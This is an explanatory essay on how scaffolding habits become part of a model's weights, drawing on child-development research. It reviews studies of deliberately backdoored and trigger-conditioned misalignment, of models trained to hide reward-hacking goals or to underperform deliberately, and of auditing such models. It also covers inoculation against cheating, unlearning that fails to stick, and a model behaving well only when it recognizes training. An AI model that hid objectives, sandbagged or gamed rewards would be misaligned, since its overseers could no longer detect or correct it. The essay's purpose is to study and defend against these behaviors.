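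Part of the explanation, which was easy to find afterwards, is that the harness usually dropped the answer options when it split up a multiple-choice question. The calls that worked on the parts were therefore answering an open question. Gringras found options in 75 of 150 inputs to the splitting step, but in at most five inputs at any position among the later calls. Models can score very differently on open and multiple-choice versions of the same question, so some of the swing may come from the test rather than from the models' conduct. A developer can find a fault like this by reading the messages between calls and fix it by editing the program, but if training had put a similar fault into the weights, there would be no such messages to read.

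If nobody has trained a model on trajectories from a harness, developers can delete the harness without understanding it and have exactly the model they started with. Once the model has been trained on those trajectories, it keeps the habit even after developers delete the harness and its instructions.

### Testing without the support

A withdrawal test works well for someone who knows what to look for, as the Harness-Zero team did with its 28 behaviors. An auditor who receives only the finished model has to guess which situations might trigger unusual behavior.

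Rare habits require many tests. If a habit appears in a share q of situations and the auditor tries n of them at random, the chance of missing it every time is

(1 − q)ⁿ

An auditor who runs 1,000 tests still has a 37 percent chance of missing a habit that appears once in 1,000 situations. Reducing that chance to 5 percent takes about 3,000 tests.

Running more tests doesn't help if the habit depends on a cue that never occurs in them. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained models to misbehave in response to a trigger, and the behavior survived safety training. More recent experiments have found that triggers can also form without anyone choosing them. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues studied models trained on code with security holes. Such training can cause what researchers call emergent misalignment, in which a model behaves badly in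 unrelated conversations, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice.

Researchers mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and trained GPT-4o on the mixture. Even when 90 percent of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4 percent of the time. But when they used a system prompt to instruct it to write its answer as a Python string, the rate was 25 percent. In another experiment, they trained a model on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

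A habit learned in a harness could become tied to a feature of the harness's prompts in the same way. An auditor would then need to test the model with prompts that resemble those used in training, which is difficult for anyone who hasn't seen the training data. Reading the model's written reasoning is also becoming a less reliable check, because frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

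### Looking inside the model

A developer who has kept the earlier version of a model can give both versions the same prompts and compare their answers. They can also compare activations, the numbers a model computes in each layer as it processes text. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which Minder and colleagues had an AI agent compare activations before and after fine-tuning. The agent identified the subject of the training much more accurately than agents that could only ask the model questions. However, these models had been trained on one narrow subject, which leaves a clear trace. Habits from months of varied training may be harder to pick out, and outsiders often have no earlier version to compare.

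Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains how to compute one. Starting from a description of a trait, researchers collect responses that show it and responses that do not, and take

v = average activations with the trait − average activations without it

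As a simplified example, suppose a model had only two activations, which average (3, 1) when it flatters the user and (1, 1) when it doesn't. Then v is (2, 0), and only the first number distinguishes flattery. A new response with activations (2.5, 4) lies three quarters of the way from the ordinary average to the flattering one, so a monitor could flag it. Developers can also change the model's behavior by replacing its activations h with

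h + αv

where a positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α suppresses it.

Monitoring a trait with persona vectors takes little compute, but someone has to think of the trait first. Steering can also produce false evidence. When Sheshadri and colleagues steered models toward honesty, using a direction computed similarly to a persona vector, the models often generated confessions to faults they did not have.

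### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden behavior, and another group tries to find it without being told what it is. In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in how it was scored and to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams that audited the model discovered the objective. This is encouraging, but it was one model, and the same people can't play again once they know the answer. In another 2025 game, Taylor and colleagues found that conversations with the models were not enough to identify those that were deliberately underperforming.

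AuditBench replaces the human teams with an AI investigator, so researchers can repeat the game many times. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 hidden behaviors, such as favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. They implanted each behavior in two ways and trained the models not to confess, again in two ways, which made 56 models. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per attempt, and an attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

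| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of the model's answer, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automatic auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

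The three best tools didn't require access to the model's activations. Without the helper model, these tools were no better than ordinary chat, largely because the investigator rarely used them or used them badly. Tools that read activations helped with some models. When the model was skeptical of AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a tool that breaks activations into recognizable topics.

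How a model had learned its behavior affected the investigator's success at least as much as the choice of tool. Some models had learned from documents that described the behavior, and others from conversations that demonstrated it. Averaged over the tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3 percent of the time on the easiest group, which had learned from documents, and 22.2 percent on the hardest, which had learned from demonstrations and had been trained more strongly not to confess. On the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

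Harness distillation also trains a model on demonstrations, so its results probably resemble the harder cases. But developers don't normally train such a model to hide its habits. The investigator was a small model from 2025, so a current one might do considerably better.

### The document inside Claude Opus 4.5

Late in 2025 a user named Richard Weiss noticed that Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes included a section called "soul_overview" when it reproduced its system prompt. Models often invent such text, but when Weiss had the model produce it ten times, the versions differed only by one missing parenthesis (Willison, 2025). Weiss eventually obtained a long document that was not part of the system prompt and that described the model's character, ethics and view of itself.

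Ten matching copies are good evidence that the model had memorized something, but not that the text was accurate. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that it was "based on a real document" and that "we did train Claude on it", according to Futurism's *Funk Soul AI Models*. The Decoder's *Leaked "Soul Doc" reveals how Anthropic programs Claude's character* also reports her confirmation. In January 2026 Anthropic published the full document, which it calls a constitution. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) reports that it is more than 35,000 tokens long, over ten times the length of the model's published system prompt.

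Researchers can sometimes recover a training text from a model's weights almost word for word. This is an exception to the claim that weights are unreadable, but it applies only when the training included the text. After context distillation, a student model that never saw the prompt may not be able to recite it. Wertsch's Estonians could recite the official Soviet history without believing it, and even a perfect copy of a document would not show which of its principles the model follows.

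### Why removed behavior comes back

If developers find a behavior they don't want, they can train the model further to suppress it. Researchers call this unlearning. One common method uses examples of what the model should forget and examples of what it should keep, and lowers

loss on the examples to keep − loss on the examples to forget

The minus sign means that training makes the model worse at predicting the second group. The behavior may then disappear from every ordinary test but return after a little retraining.

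In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether better unlearning would solve this. They trained a small model on English and Korean text, and a second one on English alone. Then they trained the first to match the second's outputs in both languages until the two behaved almost identically on these texts, with a KL divergence near zero. But when both models were trained further on Korean, the first learned it much faster. Its weights had kept something useful for Korean that no longer showed in its outputs.

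A copy that started from random weights did not have this advantage. When Lee and colleagues trained such a copy to match the unlearned model, it acquired the abilities they wanted to keep but relearned Korean slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never seen any. Distillation transfers what appears in the teacher's outputs. That was enough to carry habits into a student in Harness-Zero, but here it did not transfer an ability that the teacher no longer showed.

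Training a new model from random weights is expensive, so they also tried damaging the old one and repairing it. They replaced its weights θ with

(1 − α)θ + αβN

where N is random noise, β sets the size of the noise and α sets how much of the original to replace. They then trained the damaged model to match the undamaged one. With α at 0 nothing changes, and with α at 1 only noise is left. A larger α made relearning slower but the repair more costly. At the strongest settings, the result resisted relearning as well as a model retrained without the unwanted data, for 60 to 80 percent of the computation. People also had to label only about 0.01 percent of the training data, instead of sorting all of it.

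These models had about 100 million weights. The team also applied the method to a model with 2 billion weights, to remove knowledge useful for biological and cyber weapons. That model relearned the knowledge more slowly but scored 4.88 percent lower on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The team thinks more repair training would have reduced this loss, since they did very little of it compared with the model's original training. Still, most developers would hesitate to spend more than half the cost of a new model to remove one behavior.

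It is less clear what lasting removal would mean for a working habit. A model that has never seen Korean needs a lot of text to learn it. But almost any capable model can already check a result, and Harness-Zero needed only 487 trajectories to make checking and similar habits routine on spreadsheets. Someone could therefore train in such a habit quickly, even in a model that never had it. For habits, the more practical concern is whether suppression holds in ordinary use, when nobody is trying to undo it.

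Corrective training often works in the situations it covered. Dubiński and colleagues took GPT-4o models that had become misaligned through insecure code and trained them on 10,000 examples of good conversation. Misaligned answers almost disappeared on standard questions. They were about ten times as common with the Python format, but still only 0.41 percent of answers, so the training had removed most of the problem there too. Results were worse in a 2025 Anthropic study quoted in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, on the blog thezvi. Safety training on chat-like prompts produced good behavior in chats, but misalignment persisted when the model worked as an agent.

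### Asking for bad behavior in order to prevent it

Because removal is difficult, developers may prefer to prevent a model from absorbing a behavior. In inoculation prompting, they add a request for the unwanted behavior to the training prompts and leave the request out when people use the model.

Two teams published the method in October 2025 under the same name. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model would learn to do both. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", it later answered in English but still often used capitals.

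Their explanation is that the request makes the behavior less surprising, so training has less reason to change the model. A simplified case shows how this could work. When training raises the probability p of a recorded behavior, the slope of the loss, measured against the log-odds of the behavior, has size

1 − p

Suppose a model answers in Spanish with probability 0.2 by default and 0.9 when asked to. The slope is 0.8 without the request and 0.1 with it, so the request makes the push toward Spanish only an eighth as strong. The push toward capitals stays the same because the request doesn't mention them.

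Inoculation is the reverse of context distillation because it keeps a prompt in the training examples so that the behavior will stay tied to that prompt. Similarly, keeping the steps that loaded a skill in SkillCore's training records taught the model to keep looking for one. The forbidden-toy studies are a loose parallel, since boys who obeyed because of a serious threat were less likely to keep the rule once the threat no longer applied.

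Tan and colleagues found good support for their explanation. A prompt that described the unwanted behavior worked, and a similar prompt that left the description out did not. They also taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. After that, "You are Bob" worked as an inoculation against Spanish. (A character called Alice, who used capitals, worked less well.)

The other team, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model on cheating programs, which passed the visible test but failed on other inputs. With two of four inoculation prompts, the model wrote more correct programs after training than before, although every training example was a cheat. It had apparently learned to write better code and follow instructions without learning to cheat as much. Across several experiments, prompts that produced more of the bad behavior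 before training were usually better at preventing it afterwards, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. A developer can therefore compare candidate prompts before training, provided the model follows them.

### How inoculation fails

Inoculation is sensitive to wording. For a model that had learned to agree with users' wrong answers, Wichers and colleagues found that "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". Longer training sometimes weakened the effect. Inoculation also made two of six models more willing to misbehave when asked. Developers also have to know about a behavior before they can write an instruction that names it.

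A more serious problem is that the behavior may only have become conditional. Dubiński and colleagues used data that teaches GPT-4.1 to identify as Adolf Hitler when a question has a particular format. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31 percent of answers to such questions. They then trained ten models with the inoculation instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Tested without the instruction, seven of them claimed to be Hitler in at most 1 percent of answers. With the instruction restored, the rate was close to 100 percent, higher than without inoculation.

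Other instructions also brought the behavior back, including the opposite one, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". Results varied a great deal between training runs, but a different inoculation prompt worked in every run, and only very similar prompts undid its effect. The problem was smaller when a model trained on its own answers rather than another model's. In an experiment with deliberately false answers, restoring the inoculation prompt produced misalignment in 11.6 percent of responses instead of 21.6 percent.

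A newer variant has the same weakness. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) uses an invented word to mark bad behavior as belonging to a special environment. Every related cue that the researchers tested increased misalignment, and the behavior often appeared even when they told the model in the prompt that it was not in that environment. The model seems to have reacted more to the word than to the meaning of the sentence containing it.

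Inoculation may also appear to work partly because a model can tie everything it learns to the exact prompt it saw in training, and then show less of it under any other prompt. In experiments described in *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results*, rewording the inoculation prompt during training reduced this effect. The wanted behavior came back in ordinary use, but the unwanted behavior also increased. Dependence on the exact prompt can't be the whole explanation, because Wichers and colleagues found that unrelated instructions worked much less well than relevant ones.

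Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, found a partial remedy. They took the small share of training examples that were free of the bad behavior, 5 percent in their main experiments, and paired them with varied ordinary prompts instead of the inoculation prompt. They repeated these examples until they made up a quarter of training, so the model could learn directly what to do when nobody asks for the bad behavior. Compared with standard inoculation, the models in all six setups showed less of the bad behavior under prompts that did not request it, and on average they kept more of the wanted behavior.

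The model could still misbehave on request. To limit this, Dymkiewicz and colleagues trained models to require a password as well, and wrong passwords produced much less of the bad behavior. This may be useful to the developer who knows the password, but it makes the behavior harder for an outside auditor to find.

Developers can also inoculate a model through its activations. Chen and colleagues pushed a model's activations along the persona vector for a bad trait during training, then stopped afterwards. Anthropic describes this as a variant of inoculation prompting that uses the push instead of a prompt.

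### A harness in a detachable module

Developers can also train a behavior into something other than text or the model's own weights. Li, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Harness*, train a small module that changes a model's activations while its weights stay fixed. After each layer, the module takes the activations x and adds

s × a × U φ(Dx)

Here D compresses thousands of activations into eight numbers, φ is a simple function applied to them, and U expands the result back to full size. The scale a stays fixed after training, but developers can change the strength s at any time. For a model with 4 billion weights, the module has about 1.5 million.

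To train the module, Li and colleagues gave a model a short instruction, such as to break a problem into numbered steps, and kept its correct answers. They then trained the module to reproduce these answers without the instruction. They tried 49 combinations of instruction, model and task, and continued with the ten in which the instruction had clearly helped. In eight of these, the module recovered at least half of the instruction's benefit.

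In one case, the instruction to number the steps raised a model's success on short programming tasks from about 4 to 41 percent, and the module raised it to 66. With the module, the model wrote 4.6 numbered steps on average, compared with 4.5 under the written instruction and none without it. These steps are better evidence than the score that the module had captured the instruction, because a second module, trained on correct solutions without any instruction, reached 56 percent but left such habits unchanged.

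Instructions that hurt performance also carried over into the trained modules. Telling a model with 1 billion weights to verify its answers lowered its score on grade-school mathematics by 10.7 points, and the module trained on that instruction lowered it by 6.7. The model verified as often with the module as with the instruction. A developer who received this module without its history would have no text explaining why the model kept checking its work.

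But the developer could easily find out whether the module was responsible. Setting the strength s to zero restores the original model exactly, so the developer can always compare behavior before and after training. On a benchmark of tool use, results were good at strengths between 0.35 and 0.70, but at higher strengths the model increasingly finished without a valid answer. The benchmark had only 95 test items, so small differences between settings mean little.

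The module could also replace part of a working harness. When Li and colleagues removed the harness on the same benchmark, the module still raised the score by 9.5 points. The module cannot replace tools or stored files, for the same reason that Harness-Zero's student still needed software to run its commands.

Other small add-ons to a model's weights can be detached in the same way until developers merge them into the model, which they often do to make the model easier to use. Even a module that stays separate can have a lasting effect if someone records the model's work with the module switched on and trains another model on those records. The habit would then be in the second model's weights, and switching off the module would not remove it.

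| Where the behavior is | Can people read it? | Can people remove it? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text or program | Yes, but they have to test its effect on each model | Yes, completely, unless someone has trained the model on its records | One harness changed two models' scores in opposite directions, 35.6 points apart (Gringras) |
| Detachable module | Not as text, but they can switch it off and compare | Yes, completely, while it stays separate | Modules recovered at least half of an instruction's benefit in 8 of 10 cases (Li and colleagues) |
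| Weights | Only indirectly, although a model may recite text from its training | Often only in ordinary use, and lasting removal is expensive | Average audit success ranged from 22 to 51 percent by type of training (Sheshadri and colleagues), and removal that resisted retraining took 60 to 80 percent of the computation for a new model (Lee and colleagues) |

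## Where child development and model training differ

Vygotsky held that a mental function appears first between people and then within one person. A model that keeps checking its work after its reviewer is gone seems to fit this description. But children and models learn differently, which affects how easily external support becomes internal and whether anyone can later find or remove it.

### The case for the comparison

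In *SocialAI*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2021) objected that most reinforcement learning research followed Piaget's picture of the child as a solitary explorer. They built small simulated worlds in which an agent has to learn from others. In one, the agent must ask a guide to find the right door, but one of the two guides lies. A wizard knows which guide to trust but answers only if the agent greets him politely.

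*Language and Culture Internalisation for Human-Like Autotelic AI* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2022) proposes "autotelic" agents, which set their own goals, and which turn such exchanges into tools for directing themselves. Its example is IMAGINE, a system that receives descriptions of what it has done and later recombines the words into goals that nobody has described to it. After receiving descriptions of grasping blue things and moving green ones, it could set itself the goal of grasping a green one. The agent takes over a partner's role and does something new with it, which is close to Vygotsky's stronger sense of internalization. But programmers designed the part that invents goals, so the system doesn't show that exchange with others would produce such a part.

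*Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (2026) applies the idea to agents that learn by imitation. During training, a separate model supplies full descriptions of behavior, and the agent learns to generate compressed versions for itself.

*Position* (Musat, Tolins and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) argues that good private reasoning is dialogue turned inward, and that a model that practices with a flattering partner will learn to criticize its own reasoning poorly. According to the paper, the theory would be refuted if a model trained on ordinary step-by-step reasoning handled unfamiliar tasks as well as one trained on records of agents settling disputes. The paper also discusses the main rival explanation, that talking to itself simply gives a model more computation.

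Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, had already run a similar comparison with Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. They trained small models on solutions written as either conversations or monologues, then used reinforcement learning. After 40 steps of reinforcement learning, a Qwen model that had started with conversations solved about 38 percent of the puzzles, compared with 28 percent for one that had started with monologues. For Llama models, the figures after 150 steps were 40 and 18 percent. A Qwen model trained with reinforcement learning alone eventually caught up, and along the way it began to question and contradict itself, although it was rewarded only for accuracy and format.

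Extra computation doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) found that, in the same game, a Llama model prepared with meaningless filler as long as real reasoning did no better than an unprepared one. However, a single larger model wrote all the parts in Kim's conversations, so they were not exchanges between agents. Kim's experiment supports the idea that a conversational form is useful, whereas Vygotsky's claim was about where that form comes from.

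Wallis (2026), in *LLMs and the ZPD*, uses Vygotsky to argue almost the opposite. Wallis thinks language models have never been in a zone of proximal development (ZPD). A toddler says "duck", her grandfather takes her to the pond, and through many such exchanges she learns that words stand for things. A language model has only continued texts. When it plays chess, it may be completing a familiar kind of game record without tracking the knight from one move to the next. The paper has no experiment to decide this, and a model that did track the knight could write the same moves. The chess example also concerns GPT-3.5, which is several years old. Still, Wallis is right that reading what a culture has written is a different process from the one Vygotsky described.

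### Copying help and choosing from it

Children choose much of the help they get. At home they start most exchanges with their parents, and in the pyramid replication some asked for more help just when the tutor wanted to give less. By contrast, a distillation loss rewards a student model for matching its teacher, even where the teacher's habit is useless. The detachable module described earlier, for example, learned from an instruction to verify answers, even though that instruction lowered the model's scores.

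Distillation therefore makes migration more likely, because a student model can acquire a habit without benefiting from it or understanding it. It also makes inspection easier, since a developer who has watched the teacher model knows what to look for in the student.

Reinforcement learning makes model training more like child development because it keeps some habits and drops others. Gandhi and colleagues first trained a Llama model on examples of four habits: checking results, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backward from the target. Reinforcement learning then strengthened the first two and weakened the others. But which habits survived depended partly on what else the model had learned. Setting subgoals survived when the examples paired it only with backtracking, and so did working backward.

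The Qwen model in the same study also changed how it checked its work. Early on, it wrote remarks such as "8\*35 is 280 which is too high". Later, it tried one solution after another without comment until it found the right one. This resembles the shortening that Vygotsky observed in children's talk to themselves. It also makes inspection harder, because the transcripts contain fewer explicit checks.

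Reinforcement learning still does not account for learners who resist what they are taught. The Estonians Wertsch studied learned the official history but rejected it, whereas in training the reward determines which habits survive. The best objection to this contrast is that children's choices also depend on what works and what pleases adults. A capable model could conceivably resist too, by behaving as its trainers want only when it recognizes that it is in training. That would make it less certain that external supports had become internal, and would make the model much harder to inspect.

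### Bringing out an ability or creating one

Before anyone attaches a harness, a language model has already learned from an enormous amount of adult writing, including worked solutions, manuals and arguments about mistakes. It may be able to check its work but rarely do so. Training that makes such behavior common is called elicitation, rather than creation of a new ability. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that demonstrations and reinforcement learning can each elicit an ability or create one. Good demonstrations can teach a model something it would never have produced on its own, and reinforcement learning may only amplify what it already does.

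A rise in accuracy doesn't distinguish them, so researchers often give the earlier model many attempts at each problem. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with a 2 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 73 percent chance of solving it at least once in 64 independent attempts. If the model before training can, given enough attempts, solve nearly everything that the trained model solves, then training has mostly made rare successes common.

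In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), a different team from AutoScaffold's, tested which token choices account for a model's gains from reinforcement learning. The training had raised a 4-billion-weight model's success on 120 competition problems from 10.0 to 19.3 percent. They let the untrained model write the solutions but substituted the trained model's next token wherever the two models' first choices differed, about 4 percent of the time. Success rose to 18.4 percent, recovering nine tenths of the gain. Just making the untrained model begin with "Alright" raised success to 13.2 percent.

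So the untrained model could write most of a solution if something else chose a few of the tokens, like a child building the pyramid with a tutor. But this is weaker evidence for elicitation than it looks, because each substituted token changes everything after it, and the solutions became almost twice as long. Choosing those few tokens may also have been what the untrained model couldn't do.

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) controlled what models had learned before reinforcement learning. Its test problems applied two operations to a five-digit string, in sequences of two to four operations. One operation moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit and keeps only the last digit of the sum. The table shows results for a Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights, before and after reinforcement learning.

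| Taught beforehand | Success per attempt | Solved at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| First operation only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Both, separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Both, plus 100 combined problems | 6.4% → 45.2% | 18.0% → 48.2% |
| Both, plus 300 combined problems | 75.1% → 98.8% | 89.3% → 100% |

The model knew both operations but never combined them successfully, so reinforcement learning had no success to reinforce. After 100 combined examples, reinforcement learning did more than repeat successes that were already easy to find, since the last column also rose sharply. A Gemma model taught only the separate operations did improve. Before reinforcement learning, it had never solved a test problem, but it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) likewise found that reinforcement learning can build new combinations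 when a model has the component skills, and otherwise only amplifies what the model already does.

Working habits show a similar pattern. After the same reinforcement learning, Gandhi and colleagues' Qwen model reached about 60 percent on Countdown, while their Llama model reached 30 percent. Qwen already checked its work and backtracked before training, which Llama rarely did. Llama caught up when it was first trained on examples of these habits, even when every example reached a wrong answer.

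*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of how much a model learns from its training data. For each training example, the measure subtracts the finished model's average loss on new examples from the model's loss just before it trains on that example, then adds up the differences. If two models both start with a loss of 2 nats and end at 0.5, one that drops to 0.5 after a single example has a total of 1.5 nats, while one that improves steadily over 1,000 examples has a total of about 750. The small total is what one would expect if the model already had the ability, but it isn't proof, because one example can sometimes reveal an entire rule. The paper supports its measure with proofs and toy models rather than tests on agents.

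Harness-Zero's training seems to have elicited its 28 behaviors from the model. Ye and colleagues chose behaviors that the untrained model had shown inside the specialized harness, so it could already perform them with prompting. Such behaviors are more likely to migrate because the model has little to learn. Removing them is also less final, because suppressing the habit leaves the ability in place, and someone else's prompt or a few hundred examples may bring it out again. Developers can at least check for the ability before training by giving the model many attempts.

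Neither children nor models start from nothing, so their starting points differ only in degree. Three-year-olds recognized a correct pyramid before they could build one, and the zone of proximal development covers only functions that are already forming. The difference is still very large, because a model has already been trained on text containing many corrections of other people's work, and no child has read anything comparable before a parent first tells her to check her sums.

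### Who saves the effort

People memorize more when they have to walk far to look something up. Rereading a skill file doesn't tire a model, so it has no incentive to work without the file unless training penalizes using it or takes it away. This should make the skill less likely to become internal, and the SKILL0 agent that always had its six skill files did become dependent on them.

Yet models sometimes absorb a support that stays in place during training. In *PATS* (2026), an agent trained with skill files did better when tested without them than an agent that had never had any. Giving the files back raised its success rate from 23 to 34 percent, so it had absorbed only part of what they offered. The test used two games.

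Cui, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-to-Self*, studied models that answer questions about images with the help of tools, for example by zooming in. They trained one version with tools and another without, then tested both without tools. Among questions that a tool could help with, the share that only the tool-trained version got right peaked at about 19 percent and then fell to 14. It stayed near 2 percent where the image the model received had lost the necessary detail.

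Cui and colleagues treat the 2 percent as noise, which probably makes the 19 percent look more impressive than it is. Neither version could answer most of the questions with missing detail, so their results had little room to differ. On answerable questions, any two training runs will disagree somewhat, and comparing two runs without tools would show by how much. Even Cui and colleagues describe this kind of absorption as "limited and unstable". Their method therefore withholds the tools more and more often, has the model write what the tool would have returned, and rewards it for coming close to the real output.

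The strongest reply is that developers want to save effort even if models don't. Cui's trained model runs 3.6 times as fast without tools, and Harness-Zero's chemistry student model needed about an eighth as much input. *SkillCore* gives another motive, which is that most users got no benefit from skills. Only 3.2 percent of its 3.35 million records of agents at work contained a skill that loaded successfully and was followed by further action. Commercial pressure can therefore lead models to internalize supports, as the long walk does for people.

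Unplanned absorption is hard to detect because no one has a list of what to look for, and the agent may seem unchanged while the support is present. Developers who want to know what a model has absorbed need to test it without the support, even if they never meant to distill anything.

### Editing what the learner experiences

Developers can edit much of the help a model received out of its training records, but a parent can't remove her own reminders from a child's memory of doing homework. For *SkillCore*, another model scored each skill from 1 (useful only in a single task) to 5 (useful almost anywhere). The team deleted from the records the skills that scored 4 or 5, then checked that the remaining work still made sense, which left 10,037 edited records. Ye and colleagues similarly excluded from the loss any text in which the reviewer had slipped into its own point of view, so that the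 student would not learn to write like a reviewer.

Editing the training records makes a model more likely to internalize the chosen habits. It can also keep out unwanted habits, which is easier than removing them later. Someone who sees only the edited records can't tell that a skill file prompted the work, but a developer who also keeps the originals has a better account of what the training was meant to teach than any parent could have of a child's upbringing.

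But although developers choose the text, they have much less control over what the model learns from it. Like the smaller model described earlier, a 72-billion-weight model trained only on *SkillCore*'s edited records learned to ignore skills it needed. It loaded them in 7.0 percent of the relevant tasks, compared with 65.4 percent before training. When some unedited records were mixed in, the rate was 65.8 percent. In the experiment with poisoned fish recipes, the model misbehaved when a user mentioned a fishing trip, though nobody had written an example telling it to.

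### Earlier versions and returning habits

Zhang and Lu ran the trained and untrained models side by side for every token. Qu gave copies of the same model different training and repeated the reinforcement learning three times. Developmental psychologists can only compare different children, or the same child at different ages, which makes it hard to tell whether a child's skill came from her parents' help.

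Copies also let a developer remove a habit completely, by loading weights saved before the model acquired it. This is a serious objection to the claim that behavior in weights is hard to remove. Saved weights don't change how likely migration is, but they make a mistake much less permanent.

Restoring a model to an earlier version removes everything it has learned since. If a developer trains in a habit in March and discovers a problem with it in September, going back means repeating six months of other training and leaving out any records the affected model produced in the meantime. The developer also has to notice the problem and know roughly when it began. Restoring one copy doesn't change the copies other people have downloaded.

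People have no saved version of themselves to restore, and habits that seem to have disappeared can return. Ivan Pavlov taught dogs to salivate at a signal by feeding them after it. When he repeated the signal without food, a procedure called extinction, they stopped salivating, but after a rest the response partly came back. In later experiments with rats, a fear that had faded in one cage returned when researchers moved the animals to another. Psychologists generally conclude that extinction mostly adds new learning and leaves much of the old learning in place.

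Corrective training of models can have the same result. GPT-4o's misaligned answers almost disappeared from ordinary questions but remained more common when the prompt resembled the original training, and a model that had apparently lost its Korean relearned it unusually fast. One difference is that a model's old habit won't come back just because time passes, since fixed weights don't change on their own. A new prompt, a new harness or more training can bring it back.

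### Which inferences hold

The sound inferences from children to models are about what counts as evidence of learning, and they hold even if children and models learn in different ways. A child who succeeds with colored cards, or an agent that succeeds with skill files, may still fail without them. To show that the help caused later success, researchers need a comparison learner who practiced just as much without it. Good behavior in one setting also doesn't show that an old habit is gone.

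Similarities between children and models are only suggestive evidence about how either learns, because similar behavior can have different causes. Both seem to need practice without the aid, and both can shorten a routine as they master it. But a child may stop talking aloud because she no longer needs to explain herself, while Qwen may have stopped commenting on its checks because the comments didn't earn any reward. Kim's results make dialogue a promising way to prepare a model for reasoning, but they only weakly support Vygotsky's account of where reasoning comes from.

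We can't infer a model's motives, or how permanent its training is, from how children develop. A child who leaves a toy alone under mild pressure may have found her own reason to do so. A model trained with gentle instructions hasn't necessarily found a reason of its own, because minimizing the loss can produce the same behavior without one. Nor can we assume that a model will absorb only what it finds useful, as a child might. Developers may also be able to go back and start again, which a parent can't do.
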